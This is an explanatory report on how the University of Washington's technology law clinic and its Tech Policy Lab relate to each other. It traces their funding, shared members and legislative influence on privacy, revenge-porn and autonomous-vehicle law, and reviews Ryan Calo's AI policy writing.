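# The University of Washington's Technology Law Clinic, the Tech Policy Lab and Ryan Calo

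## How the clinic and the lab are organized, and who belongs to both

The University of Washington, a public university in Seattle, has two units that work on the law and policy of new technology. In the School of Law's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic ("the clinic"), students have researched technology questions and drafted policy since 2003, mostly for Washington State lawmakers and officials. The Tech Policy Lab ("the lab") is a research unit founded in 2013 by professors of law, information science and computer science. Its founders include Ryan Calo, a law professor who writes about robotics, privacy and artificial intelligence (AI). Both units have worked on self-driving cars, privacy and AI. The law school runs the clinic and is one of the lab's three home schools, and several people have belonged to both units. Whether the two ever acted as a single operation depends first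 on where each gets its questions, money and members.

### How the clinic works

In a law school clinic, students do real legal work under a teacher's supervision. The usual clients, as Parry explained in *Tech Can Be Tricky* (2022), are people who need legal advice and cannot afford a lawyer. Students in the technology clinic instead work for legislators, state agencies and cities, for whom they write reports, briefings or draft laws.

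William Covington founded the clinic after more than twenty years in telecommunications. Covington's curriculum vitae lists work in legal aid, then as director of King County's cable television office, and then as counsel for a cable company and for AT&T Wireless, where the work included relations with state and local legislators. The clinic's first money came from a cy pres grant, according to *UW's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* (2019), an article in the state bar association's magazine, NWLawyer. Courts make such grants when part of a class action settlement cannot practically reach the people it was meant for, sending that money to an organization whose work serves a related purpose.

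Each year Covington wrote to the legislature to ask which emerging technologies needed legal research, and also took suggestions from contacts in industry and government. Covington picked about a dozen student applicants with a mix of backgrounds and technical skill, and they stayed for a full academic year. Before drafting anything, they heard from engineers, programmers, legislators, other lawyers and the public affairs staff of technology companies. Some projects were exploratory. One team looked at whether a public utility could provide fiber internet in King County and found that it was not financially feasible at the time. Other projects, including the clinic's work on self-driving cars, were meant to produce a bill from the start.

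Deborah Eddy, who served in the legislature from 2007 to 2012 and worked with the clinic in its early years, told NWLawyer that lobbyists still drive the discussion in Olympia, the state capital, but that the clinic steadily weakens their control of it. Eddy is sympathetic to the clinic, but her remark explains why a busy legislator would want a student report, since it is legal research that no interested party has paid for.

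The clinic's methods have since widened, and its students now investigate the state as well as advise it. For 2024–25, UW Law's *About the Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* lists research for the state's AI Task Force and projects that begin with public records requests, which oblige agencies to disclose documents. One set of requests goes to police agencies about software said to recognize emotions, and another goes to the Department of Corrections about its monitoring of social media.

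### From a survey to a statute: the privacy office

The clinic's best-documented success is the state privacy office. In April 2015 Governor Jay Inslee named Alex Alben Washington's first chief privacy officer (*Meet Washington's First Chief Privacy Officer*, Government Technology). Alben, who had taught at the law school as an adjunct, went to the clinic for help. Six students worked with him to survey what personal data state agencies collected and how they handled it, and proposed improvements, the University of Washington reported when the resulting law passed. The agencies held millions of electronic records containing such data, from unemployment claims, driver licenses and vehicle registrations.

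The students then helped draft an executive order, a directive that a governor can issue to state agencies without a legislative vote. Inslee issued it in January 2016 as Executive Order 16-01, which set up an Office of Privacy and Data Protection. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 2875* (2016), the office was to press agencies to collect less data, monitor the sale of personal information to third parties, examine how long agencies kept records, follow up on citizens' complaints and run a yearly privacy review and training.

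A later governor can withdraw an executive order, so the next step was a statute. House Bill 2875, whose prime sponsor was Representative Norma Smith, put the office into law and added to its duties training for local governments, performance measures open to review by the legislature's audit committee, and a report at least every four years on residents' access to broadband. The House passed the bill 97 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 8. Inslee signed it on April 1, 2016, and it took effect on June 9.

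Accounts differ on how much the students contributed. NWLawyer credits them with drafting the order, UW Law with drafting the legislation, and the university's news office only with helping to draft the order. Covington called them "the arms and legs" of both. The news office's account is the safest, since the office wrote it within days of the signing and had interviewed Alben, who praised the quality and speed of the work. The students' connection to the bill is less direct. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report SHB 2875* (2016) lists Smith, Alben and two other technology officials as witnesses, but no students. It also records testimony that the bill "moves the Governor's Executive Order into statute", so if the students helped write the order, part of their work reached the statute through it, whoever drafted the bill.

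### House Bill 1788: the bill that did not pass

UW Law also states that clinic students "contributed to the passage of Washington House Bill 1788", a 2015 bill on revenge porn, the publication of sexual images without the consent of the person shown. According to NWLawyer, that bill stalled in committee and a similar one became law. LegiScan's *WA HB1788* also shows that the bill stalled. It was introduced on January 28, 2015, and the House Public Safety Committee heard it once, on February 13. After that, the log lists only resolutions carrying it over from one session to the next until it died.

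Four students wrote the background report, *Sexual Exploitation in the Digital Age* by Ali, Conley and colleagues (2015). One of them, Charlotte Lunday, consulted with legislators and testified in the House, as Feit reported in *Image Wars* (2015). At the February hearing, the students told the committee that in one month they had found 179 Washington residents on one revenge porn website, some with a driver's license or Social Security number beside the pictures. The Spokesman-Review's *House panel tries to blend 2 revenge porn bills* opened with that finding.

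The committee was also considering a second bill, House Bill 1272, from Representative Vincent Buys, which treated a first offense as a misdemeanor. Legal Voice, a women's advocacy group, objected that cases would be too hard to prove because the bill required intent to cause emotional distress. House Bill 1788 did not require that intent, and it made even a first offense a felony. It applied to anyone who knowingly disclosed an image obtained in circumstances that indicated it was private, and who knew or should have known that the subject had not consented. The committee's chairman, Roger Goodman, told the supporters to agree on one bill within a week.

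On February 20 the committee approved a substitute for House Bill 1272. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1272* (2015), the substitute "removes the original provisions of the bill" and creates a new crime of disclosing intimate images. The text of Substitute House Bill 1272 (2015) closely resembles that of the rival House Bill 1788 (2015). In both, the crime depends on whether the image was obtained in circumstances where "a reasonable person would know or understand" that it should stay private. The exceptions for voluntary public exposure and for disclosures in the public interest match almost word for word. Both texts also define mobile services by "section 13-214 of the public utilities act", an odd citation because Washington numbers its laws by the Revised Code of Washington. Either the committee copied House Bill 1788 or both drafts borrowed from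 the same out-of-state model. Copying is more likely because the committee was openly trying to merge the two bills, but that wouldn't show who first wrote the shared text.

The full legislature then softened the penalty. Under the enacted law, a first offense is a gross misdemeanor and only later ones are felonies, and the offender must have known, or had reason to know, that disclosure would cause harm, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report 2E2SHB 1272* (2015). The bill passed 90 to 0 in the House and 44 to 0 in the Senate in a special session. House Bill 1788 would also have let victims sue for damages. That idea became law separately through House Bill 2160, which had the same lead sponsor, Representative Wylie, as the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2160* (2015) shows.

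UW Law names the wrong bill, but its underlying claim is defensible. Clinic students supplied research and testimony for a bill that failed, though much of its language survived in another bill. Legal Voice, a King County prosecutor and victims who told their stories in public also pushed for the same result.

### How the lab works, and who pays for it

Microsoft gave $1.7 million to found the Tech Policy Lab, and two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Peter Lee, spoke at the launch in September 2013, according to UW Computer Science & Engineering's *UW Tech Policy Lab launched*. Calo's curriculum vitae puts the lab's annual research budget at $500,000 to $800,000, so the gift would cover about two to three and a half years of research at that rate.

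Three professors, one from each home school, lead the lab as equals with the title Faculty Co-Director. The first three were Calo from the law school, Batya Friedman from the Information School and Tadayoshi Kohno from computer science. Aylin Caliskan of the Information School joined them in January 2024, and Friedman is now emeritus. The Co-Directors set the research and teaching agenda, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025). A small group of Faculty Associates, eight in 2025, adds expertise in fields ranging from linguistics to urban planning but does not set the agenda. Teams of professors, staff and students write research papers and white papers, build toolkits for policymakers and hold public lectures. An informal group of ten to fifteen students also meets weekly, usually at the law school, to discuss technology news.

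A clinic project usually starts because a legislator or official wants something, while a project at the Tech Policy Lab starts with a professor. The lab describes its research as "driven exclusively by faculty interest". To support this, it accepts only unrestricted gifts from private donors, with no contract and no promised "products, results, or deliverables of any kind". Government and foundation grants follow separate procedures.

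Under the rule, Microsoft cannot commission a study of a privacy bill, set its questions or demand to approve the text, and a professor who publishes something unwelcome has broken no agreement. This protects against the crudest form of influence, and does so better than a promise to disclose sponsors would.

The rule about gifts does less to prevent slower kinds of influence. A donor who cannot direct this year's research can still decline to give next year, and researchers know it. The rule also does not cover access. Microsoft and the lab jointly organized a workshop on privacy remedies in 2020, and a lab research assistant prepared the workshop report. They later co-hosted an event for the winners of an AI ethics award. Two of the three former students profiled in the lab's anniversary report went on to work on responsible AI at Microsoft. None of this is improper, and none of it shows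 that a donor changed a finding. But Microsoft has an interest in Washington's technology laws, and the lab lists its funders without amounts, so readers cannot judge how much it depends on any one of them.

The clinic is not free of industry contact either. Company representatives brief its students, and its present director came to it from private practice.

### The people who belong to both

The clinic's director, Jevan Hutson, is the most direct personal link between the units. As a law student, Hutson was the clinic's lead AI policy advocate in 2019–2020 and earned a JD in 2020, according to DWT's *Jevan Hutson*, a profile by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hutson then worked in privacy law for years, including in the legal departments of Microsoft and Meta, before joining the law faculty in 2024 as an acting assistant professor and succeeding Covington as the clinic's director.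 The lab's 2025 list of Faculty Associates includes Covington but not Hutson. The Tech Policy Lab (2026) later announced Hutson's "new role" there, alongside "ongoing work" as the clinic's director. Hutson is also not on the lab's list of former students. The AI advocacy of 2019–2020 was therefore clinic work rather than lab work.

Several students have ties to both the clinic and the Tech Policy Lab. For example, the lab introduces Ilinca Slabu as a member of the clinic. Jenna Lee and Michelle Ullman held the Hazelton Fellowship, a position for law students at the lab.

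| Person | In the clinic | In the lab |
|---|---|---|
| William Covington | Founder, and director from 2003 until Hutson took over | Faculty Associate by June 2024 |
| Jevan Hutson | Student advocate 2019–2020; now director | Faculty Associate by November 2026 |
| David O'Hair | Student | Student; co-author with Calo and Kohno of a 2018 paper on tricking robots |
| Ilinca Slabu | Student | Student, on the 2025 roll |
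| Jenna Lee | Student, 2023–24 | Hazelton Fellow by June 2024 |
| Michelle Ullman | Student, 2023–24 | Hazelton Fellow by June 2024 |
| Ryan Calo | No recorded role | Co-founder and Faculty Co-Director since 2013 |

The last row matters most for the question of influence. There is no record that Calo ever taught in, supervised or advised the clinic. Calo came to the university in 2012, when the clinic was nine years old. Calo's curriculum vitae lists three courses since then, on torts, administrative law, and technology policy and ethics. UW Law's *Ryan Calo* lists the lab and two other university ventures that Calo co-founded, but no post at the clinic. Colleagues in the same building may have given each other informal advice that left no record. But a shared employer is not enough evidence to credit Calo with the clinic's bills or the clinic with Calo's scholarship.

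### One pamphlet, two accounts

By late June 2024, the law school's site and then the lab's had featured the same piece of student work. Washington enacted the My Health My Data Act in April 2023, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and left people worried about who could see their health records. The act covers health information that the older federal privacy law does not. It requires companies to get consent before collecting such data and restricts geofencing, the use of phone locations to detect who enters a place such as a health clinic.

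Five law students spent the school year working on the act and wrote a pamphlet explaining it to the public, for distribution at the campus health center and in King County's libraries. They worked with Representative Vandana Slatter and met with staff of the state Attorney General's Office and professionals from the university's Information School. UW Law's *My Health My Data* describes the work as entirely a clinic project, names all five students and identifies Covington as the clinic's director.

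The lab published its own version, *TPL students work to protect residents' health data* (2024), in which "TPL" is the lab. It credits the law school's report and repeats several of its sentences nearly unchanged, but it omits the clinic's name and describes Covington instead as a "TPL Faculty Associate". It names only three of the five students: Lee and Ullman, the two fellows, and Caroline Dolan, whose link to the lab was regular attendance at the weekly discussions. It leaves out Benjamin MacLean and Anushka Parihar, who had no stated tie to the lab.

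The pamphlet was the clinic's, and some of the people who made it also belonged to the lab. Every fact in the lab's version can be true and still give the misleading impression that the pamphlet was a joint project. A joint project would need both units to have acted as units, for example by choosing the topic together, sharing the supervision or putting both names on the result, and neither account describes anything like that. A meeting with staff of the Information School, one of the lab's parent units, is not a contribution from the lab.

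The same caution applies to how the clinic and the lab describe themselves more broadly. In its anniversary report, the lab lists its founding schools and three research groups as campus partners, but not the clinic. UW Law says clinic students draw on computer science, information science and design, which are also the lab's disciplines, but it does not mention the lab.

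## Self-driving cars: advice to the state and advice to the city

Self-driving cars are the only subject on which the clinic and the lab each wrote full reports, so if either used the other's work, it should show here. The clinic's students began in 2013 and wrote mainly for the state, while the lab's team published in 2017 and wrote for Seattle. Their advice seems to conflict on the power of cities to make their own rules.

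### Three stages for a state law

By May 2014 four states and the District of Columbia had laws on testing automated vehicles on public roads, and Washington had none. Barker, Pleasants and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Vehicles*, a paper by five clinic students under Covington's supervision, recommended that the legislature act in three stages:

1. Testing. Only manufacturers could run the vehicles, after posting a bond, and a trained person in the front seat had to be able to take over quickly.
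2. Special licenses. Public transport workers could use the vehicles, and so could people whose disabilities keep them from driving.
3. General use. Members of the public could get licenses, and the legislature would drop rules that suit only an immature technology, such as Nevada's minimum test mileage.

The students wanted the first stage at once, with the timing of the others depending on test results. Google held that existing traffic codes allowed testing, and the students agreed, provided that a driver sat in the driver's seat. They added that companies might already be testing in Washington without regulators knowing. A statute would let the state supervise the tests, and the bond would pay for damage and keep all but the most serious developers off the streets.

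The paper also noted that where a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may set only an identical standard. Vehicles that the state buys for its own use are exempt from this limit, so Washington could have run a pilot program under stricter rules. The paper's drafting was less careful than its legal analysis. The students proposed building on a 2013 bill, but they called it House Bill 1649 in their comparison of state laws and House Bill 1439 in their recommendation, so a legislator could not be sure which bill they meant.

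The city of Bellevue, Seattle's neighbor, also used the clinic's research. In December 2014 it was adding a policy on new vehicle technology to its long-term plan. McDonald (2014), in *2014 Comprehensive Plan Update*, a city planner's memo, attached the clinic's first paper on the subject, the Technology Law and Policy Clinic's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), in a version from that October. McDonald also borrowed from the paper, and both texts suggest, in the same words, that driverless taxis and car sharing could beat private cars on safety, cost and efficiency. The policy only had Bellevue monitor such technologies and adopt them "as appropriate", so the students' paper served only as background to the decision.

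### A draft for the Uniform Law Commission

The University of Washington Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic did its most detailed work on vehicles for the Uniform Law Commission, a national body that drafts model laws for the states to adopt. Robert Lloyd, a University of Tennessee law professor on the commission's subcommittee for autonomous vehicles, asked the students for forward-looking ideas. Their response, *Autonomous Vehicle Law Report and Recommendations to the ULC* (2014), compares the laws of California, Florida, Michigan, Nevada and the District of Columbia and offers draft wording.

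Much of the advice combines existing rules from other states. The students adopted Nevada's test permits, which were limited to certain roads and weather, and its requirement that a vehicle model complete 10,000 miles in controlled conditions before going on public roads. They also adopted California's training requirement for test drivers and its ten-day deadline for reporting crashes. For insurance, they preferred Michigan's rule, which required proof of coverage but set no minimum, to the $5 million required by California, Florida and Nevada. They saw no evidence that test vehicles were more dangerous than ordinary cars and worried that the higher requirement would shut out small companies.

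The students also had ideas of their own, such as lights around the license plate that would come on only in autonomous mode. Police and witnesses could then tell whether a person or the car had been driving before a crash. Nevada used colored plates to identify automated vehicles, but those could not show whether a car was driving itself at a given moment.

That question mattered because of how the students divided liability. They expected most owners to switch between manual and autonomous driving for decades. A negligent driver would be liable for a crash in manual mode, and the manufacturer would be liable for a crash the vehicle caused in autonomous mode. But this gives a driver who sees danger ahead a reason to leave the car in control, since taking the wheel also means accepting liability.

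They responded with a draft provision on "passive monitoring". The driver would not have to watch the road actively while the car drives itself, but would have to sit upright and face forward, stay awake and sober, keep the road at least in peripheral vision, check now and then that the car is working properly, and take over when safety requires it. Holding a newspaper in front of the face would break the rule. The duty would last until state or federal regulations lifted it.

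The provision formally closes the gap, but it would be hard to enforce because a police officer who can spot a newspaper can't tell whether a driver is only half paying attention to the road. It also fits poorly with the clinic's May paper, which had reserved a stage for people whose disabilities keep them from driving. Under the December draft, those people would have to wait, because someone able to see the road and take over had to be in the driver's seat. The students left room for regulators to allow exceptions later.

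The work shows that the clinic had a reputation outside Washington, but it could not directly change Washington's law, because a uniform law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

### The lab's report for Seattle

The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *Driverless Seattle* appeared in March 2017 and lists eight contributors, including Calo. Graduate students in urban planning, law, business and communications did research for it, supervised by the lab's staff and faculty. Challenge Seattle, a group led by chief executives of the region's companies, paid for the students through its investment in the university's new Mobility Innovation Center. The university announced the report as the center's first product.

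That comes close to a commission, though the lab repeated in the report that faculty interest alone drives its research. Neither text describes the executives as setting questions or approving findings. But a business group paid for a report that advises the city to build relationships with vehicle companies, and readers should take that funding into account when weighing the advice.

The lab's team urged policymakers to stop talking about a single "self-driving car", because the term covers machines that need different rules. One car may only park itself, while another drives itself on the freeway and returns control to the driver at the exit. The team recommended using the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels instead, which run from 0, no automation, to 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. Up to Level 2, the human must monitor the road. At Level 3, the system monitors it but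 may prompt the human to take over, and at Level 4 it doesn't need the human to take over within the conditions it was designed for. A law against distracted driving therefore makes sense at Level 2 but little sense at Level 4.

Loose names can also mislead buyers. The team cited German officials who had criticized the name "Autopilot" for Tesla's Level 2 system because it suggested that drivers need not pay attention. The type of automation also affected its legality in Washington, where individual automated vehicles were legal but state rules on the distance between vehicles prohibited linked convoys.

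Most of the report covers how the vehicles would affect a city. The team advised Seattle to plan for a mix of human and automated driving until at least 2050. Traffic could improve if people shared automated vehicles and get worse if everyone owned one. Traffic fines brought in $29.2 million, or 2.6 percent of the city's main operating fund, and at least 70 percent of that came from parking tickets. Cars that could move themselves when the meter ran out would seldom get those tickets. If only wealthier people could afford such cars, everyone else would pay the remaining fines.

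The team took no side on the central political choice, which was whether the city should promote Seattle as a center for the technology, leave companies largely alone, or impose strict limits until the vehicles had a proven record elsewhere. It asked the city to choose one strategy and apply it consistently. Scott Kubly, the city's transportation director, called the report "a solid foundation for next steps" at its launch, but his praise is weak evidence that the city later used it.

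The lab's report does not mention the clinic's. Its bibliography lists about thirty works, including an edition of a RAND Corporation guide that the clinic had also used, but none of the clinic's papers. Its acknowledgments mention neither the clinic nor Covington. None of its eight contributors is named as an author on the clinic's vehicle papers, but the report to the Uniform Law Commission names no authors, so a student may have worked on both that report and the lab's. When the clinic's students next advised the state, a year and a half later, their slides did not mention *Driverless Seattle*.

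### Six recommendations to the state

House Bill 2970 created the state's Autonomous Vehicle Work Group in 2018. The clinic's students helped lobby for the bill, according to NWLawyer. The State Transportation Commission convened the group and had to send recommendations to the governor and legislature every year. The group's Executive Committee included legislators, agency heads and Alex Alben, the privacy officer who had worked with the clinic on the state privacy office.

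Six students presented their advice to that committee on October 24, 2018. One was David O'Hair, who also belonged to the lab. Jung, O'Hair and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, made six recommendations, which the Washington State Transportation Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Work Group 2018 Annual Report* (2019) explains further:

1. Preempt local regulation, meaning that the state would bar cities and counties from making their own rules and so avoid a patchwork of them.
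2. Update definitions in state law, such as "driver" and "operator", which assume a human at the wheel.
3. Use self-certification, under which companies vouch for their own vehicles and the state does not judge whether they are fit for testing.
4. Improve infrastructure, including signs, road markings and equipment that lets roads communicate with vehicles.
5. Place liability on automated systems and their manufacturers while the systems are driving.
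6. Update data security laws to protect drivers and users.

The third recommendation departs from the clinic's earlier advice. In 2014 the students wanted manufacturers to give the licensing agency objective proof from controlled tests, but four years later they were willing to accept the company's word. In their slides, they described their mission as supporting legislation favorable to innovation, and quoted trucking companies and Uber welcoming new federal guidance that warned states against creating barriers. They quoted no city officials, although the first recommendation would have taken power away from cities.

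The committee did not vote on any of the six, and the commission marked them all as needing further evaluation. The only proposal the commission endorsed that year was one from the safety subcommittee for a $750,000 study of the vehicles' effects on health, with attention to disadvantaged groups. In considering unequal effects, the proposal is closer to the lab's report than to the clinic's slides, but there is no sign that the subcommittee took the idea from the lab.

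In *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Covington restated the six recommendations and told the work group that they needed to be checked against practice elsewhere. By August 2019 the clinic had written to every state and was in contact with officials from 27 of them and from the city of Boston. Its questions now covered local government activity and social justice. These inquiries were a sounder basis for advice on preemption than the few statutes in the 2018 slides, but they came after the advice had been given.

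### Where the clinic and the lab disagree

The clinic and the lab largely agree on definitions. The clinic's 2014 report had already predicted a "hodge-podge" of vehicles at different levels of automation and asked for rules to cover all of them. The clinic still needed one legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, because a statute has to state what it applies to. The students proposed any vehicle that can drive without active human control or monitoring "for any duration of time", so that a manufacturer could not avoid the law by arguing that its car needed supervision for most of a trip. The lab's levels help a planner understand what a given car can do, and a state could use them alongside the clinic's definition.

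The clinic and the lab disagree even less about liability. Over time, the clinic came to place more of it on the manufacturer. In its May 2014 paper, the clinic expected that the first private users would have to accept the risk themselves. Its December report split liability by driving mode, and its 2018 slides placed it on the system and its maker. The lab's team proposed no rule, but told Seattle that courts and the state would settle the matter and that the city should follow developments and talk to insurers.

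The advice on local power is harder to reconcile, but it isn't contradictory. The students advised the legislature on what authority cities should have, while the lab's team advised Seattle on how to use the authority it already had and warned that federal or state law might remove some of it. A city can plan under current law while the legislature debates changing it.

In practice, though, the clinic's advice would have ruled out some of the lab's options for Seattle. The students cited laws from Texas and Nevada as noteworthy examples. Nevada's law voids local rules on the technology and forbids local taxes and fees on it. Under a similar law, Seattle could still train its police, revise its traffic forecasts, build infrastructure and run its own automated buses. But it could not limit certain levels of automation or tax automated vehicles to replace lost parking fines, both of which the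 lab's team had listed as options, so it would be largely unable to pursue the strategy of strict limits.

Each side has a reasonable case. Cars cross city boundaries many times a day, and a company cannot easily reprogram them each time. But the city bears the congestion, crowded curbs and lost revenue. Neither unit answered or acknowledged the other's argument.

### What reached the law

Self-certification is the only one of the six recommendations that is clearly in Washington law, and it was state practice before the clinic proposed it. Governor Inslee authorized a testing program by executive order in 2017, and eight companies had certified themselves by late 2018. In 2020 the legislature put the program into statute through House Bill 2676. Its sponsor, Representative Shelley Kloba, had access to the students' advice as a member of the work group's Executive Committee, but the bill's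 main features do not follow that advice closely. The bill required companies to register with the Department of Licensing and carry at least $5 million in insurance, according to the Washington House Democrats. The clinic had opposed that kind of fixed minimum in 2014. Companies must also report to the department each year, according to a legislative staff summary.

Attempts at state preemption have repeatedly failed. A 2023 bill from Senator Matt Boehnke would have given the state sole control of fully autonomous vehicles (Association of Washington Cities, *Washington sets rules of the road for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2023). In 2024 the Senate heard rival bills, one backed by industry and the other by labor unions (Brice and Yuan, 2024). A House bill to require a human safety operator (BillTrack50, *HB1984*, 2025) died in March 2026. With industry and unions at odds, the legislature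 has passed neither side's program.

In 2026, Boehnke tried again in the Washington State Legislature with *Senate Bill 6243*, parts of which resemble the clinic's 2018 list. The bill would have stopped local governments from banning self-driving vehicles, requiring permits for them or setting special requirements. It would also have let companies certify their own compliance and treated the automated system as the driver under traffic law. Cities would still have managed their streets, and could have taxed robotaxi companies at the same rates as ride-hailing companies such as Uber.

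The resemblance does not prove that the clinic influenced the bill. Under the bill, the system is deemed to "satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator". Those words match a Michigan statute that the students quoted in their slides, but any drafter could have taken them directly from Michigan or from another state that had copied them. The bill did not adopt the students' fifth recommendation. It settled who counts as the driver for traffic offenses and required $1 million in insurance, but did not make manufacturers liable for injuries.

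The Association of Washington Cities (2026) recorded in April that Senate Bill 6243 did not pass. In March, the House Transportation Committee had held a session on future rules, with presentations from Waymo, which runs robotaxis, and from regulators in California and Arizona (Washington State Legislature, *Committee Documents*, 2026). By August, Waymo was testing a new model in Seattle and Bellevue (Pepin, *Driverless Waymo robotaxis descend on Seattle*, 2026). The legislature last amended the state's 2020 testing statute in 2021.

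## Calo's AI policy primer and the lab's policy work

Calo wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) ("the primer") for a symposium marking fifty years of the UC Davis Law Review, which published it that December. It lists the questions that AI raises for lawmakers and is written for people new to the subject. The clinic's students were already advising Washington lawmakers on technology, so a guide by a professor at their law school is an obvious place to look for a link between the clinic and the lab.

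### What the primer covers

Calo defined AI as a set of techniques for "approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition using machines". He set no minimum level of complexity, so the definition can cover a phone's autocorrect as well as a driverless car. It suits planning better than drafting, because a statute this broad would regulate both. He gave the same definition to the Little Hoover Commission, a California state oversight body, in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (2018). Most of the recent progress in AI had come from machine learning, in which a system gets better at a task over time, often by finding patterns in data. The techniques were decades old, but computers had become faster, data more plentiful and policymakers more interested. Calo could find no congressional hearing on AI before 2016.

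Calo chose the word "policy" over "ethics" for two reasons. First, people disagree about ethics and no authority settles the disagreements, whereas a policy is final once a government adopts it. Second, a company faces no penalty for dropping an ethical principle, so the few firms that dominate AI have reason to prefer principles to binding rules.

He added that the government has sometimes attacked industry codes as restraints on trade. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a "canon of ethics" that prohibited certain bidding practices. The case complicates his point about enforcement, because the government objected that the code constrained engineers too much. Codes can evidently bind an industry's members when they serve the industry, which supports Calo's advice to look at who writes them and why.

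Calo also rejected the term "governance", because many writers who use it assume that power should pass from the state to others. "Policy" leaves room for new laws without requiring them, and in 2017 he doubted that general laws on AI were wise or even feasible yet.

He grouped the main questions under five headings:

| Heading | Questions for policymakers |
|---|---|
| Justice and equity | How can AI work equally well for everyone? How should it help make decisions such as whom to parole? |
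| Use of force | What does "meaningful human control" over a decision to kill require? Who answers for a machine's mistake? |
| Safety and certification | How safe must a machine be, and who tests it? Does software that does a surgeon's or lawyer's work need a license? What new security standards do such systems need? |
| Privacy and power | How can the law protect people when AI infers intimate facts from ordinary data? How can smaller companies and universities get enough data without sacrificing privacy? |
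| Taxation and labor | What support will displaced workers need? What will replace the income tax they paid? |

Calo thought "safer than humans" was an inadequate standard for driverless cars because it does not specify which humans, with what safety equipment, or in what conditions. He listed government testing, outside certification and self-certification as ways to check a machine, but did not choose among them. Ten months later, the clinic's students advised the state to choose self-certification.

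Four more issues apply across the headings: where government should put its AI expertise, how it can shape the market through research funding and purchases, how to remove legal obstacles to outside scrutiny, and how to correct false ideas of what AI is. The legal obstacles include trade secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

### Consequential decisions about people

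By 2017, criminal justice agencies were using algorithms to help decide whom to police, whom to parole and how long to keep people in prison. Calo treated this separately from the general problem of biased software because government decisions about people are subject to guarantees such as due process. He divided the problem into three parts. Suppose a parole board wants software to score each prisoner's risk of reoffending.

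The board would first work out what its present procedure is for. A hearing might exist to get the facts right, to let the prisoner answer and to reach a decision soon. Such aims often conflict. The Sixth Amendment, for example, requires a speedy criminal trial but also protections that take a lot of work.

Next, the board would ask which of these aims a machine can serve. Deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, may show that certain prisoners reoffend more often but not explain why. Calo doubted that such a result could support a search warrant or a judge's finding of fact. He thought some acts of judgment, such as a pardon, might not suit machines at all, and that human dignity might rule out letting even a well-designed machine end life support.

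The last part is to design and test the system. Experts widely agreed that it should be fair, accountable and transparent, but Calo thought they had neglected efficiency, since a perfect process that reaches only a handful of people a year doesn't help anyone else. Accuracy also matters, since rolling a die to set a prison sentence would be transparent and unbiased but unfair. Researchers had found that making a system more transparent or less biased can make it less accurate, so the board would have to decide how much of one quality to trade for another.

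Even then, the prisoner might not be able to examine the software. Calo cited a 2016 Wisconsin case, *Loomis*, in which the court let a defendant challenge his risk score but not the algorithm behind it.

These steps give the board questions to ask, but they don't rank its aims when those aims conflict, which is where most political disagreement lies. Calo acknowledged this limit, calling the primer "a roadmap, not the road itself". A statute has to define what is allowed, as House Bill 2644, Washington's 2020 bill on AI-enabled profiling, tried to do.

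### Expertise and extinction

Calo thought people exaggerate how far law lags behind technology. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, polices "unfair and deceptive" practices, a standard broad enough to cover new products. He thought the more serious problem was that government lacked expertise, and so either took companies' word or failed to decide. His possible remedies included technical staff in every branch of government and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in the 1990s.

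The clinic's students do a little of this work for Washington, but they leave after a year. Calo also wanted government to have a laboratory to test companies' claims, and the students don't have one.

At the end of the primer, Calo rejected the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. He relied on AI researchers who saw no path to machines that could match people in every domain, and wrote that nothing in the field suggested a way to fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. He also repeated others' observation that warnings of such a threat came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI, though he named the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an exception.

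Both points describe 2017 and no longer hold. A single general-purpose model can now write software, answer questions in law or medicine, and carry out long tasks as an agent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the warnings were coming from inside the AI labs and reaching Congress. Experts still disagree widely. The highest estimate of the risk in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer whom Calo had cited in 2017, called any figure a wild guess and thought nuclear catastrophe much more likely.

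Calo's other arguments depend less on the state of the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that destroys the Earth to make paperclips. Calo thought it unlikely that a machine would be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit humanity. But Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are separate, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue a foolish goal, and Calo gave no reason to expect a more capable machine to have better goals.

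His strongest argument was that time spent on extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. How much that should count depends on the size of the extinction risk, and he conceded that even a remote chance of disaster deserved some thought.

### What Calo argues now

Calo's book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* came out in late 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, went through its four steps with him:

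1. Define the technology and identify what is new about it.
2. Work out how it affects people, institutions and society.
3. Analyze those effects against a stated view of what the law should achieve.
4. Recommend a response from the full range of legal options.

Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, praised it as the "systematic, coherent and teachable method" that the field had lacked. The method's third step partly fills the gap in the primer by requiring anyone who recommends a rule to state how they rank the parole board's aims, though it doesn't provide a ranking itself.

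Calo's warning about the first step comes from Nevada, which based an early driverless-car law on Google's vehicle. The law covered any car in which a computer did what a driver would do, including luxury cars that could park themselves. Nevada had to repeal it within a year. In Future Knowledge's *Law and Technology*, a recorded talk with the law professor Danielle Citron, Calo recalled helping to rewrite the law while at Stanford. The clinic's students later borrowed from Nevada's testing rules, so they may have used some of his work, though there is no evidence that he worked on the provisions they chose.

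In the same talk, Calo kept almost the same definition of AI but discussed newer systems, including AI agents, which carry out a goal over many steps. He argued that developers have a stronger case for being held liable only when they were careless if they can demonstrate adequate safeguards and a broad benefit to society, such as relieving people of unpaid paperwork. Their case is weaker, in his view, if agents mainly replace paid workers and concentrate wealth.

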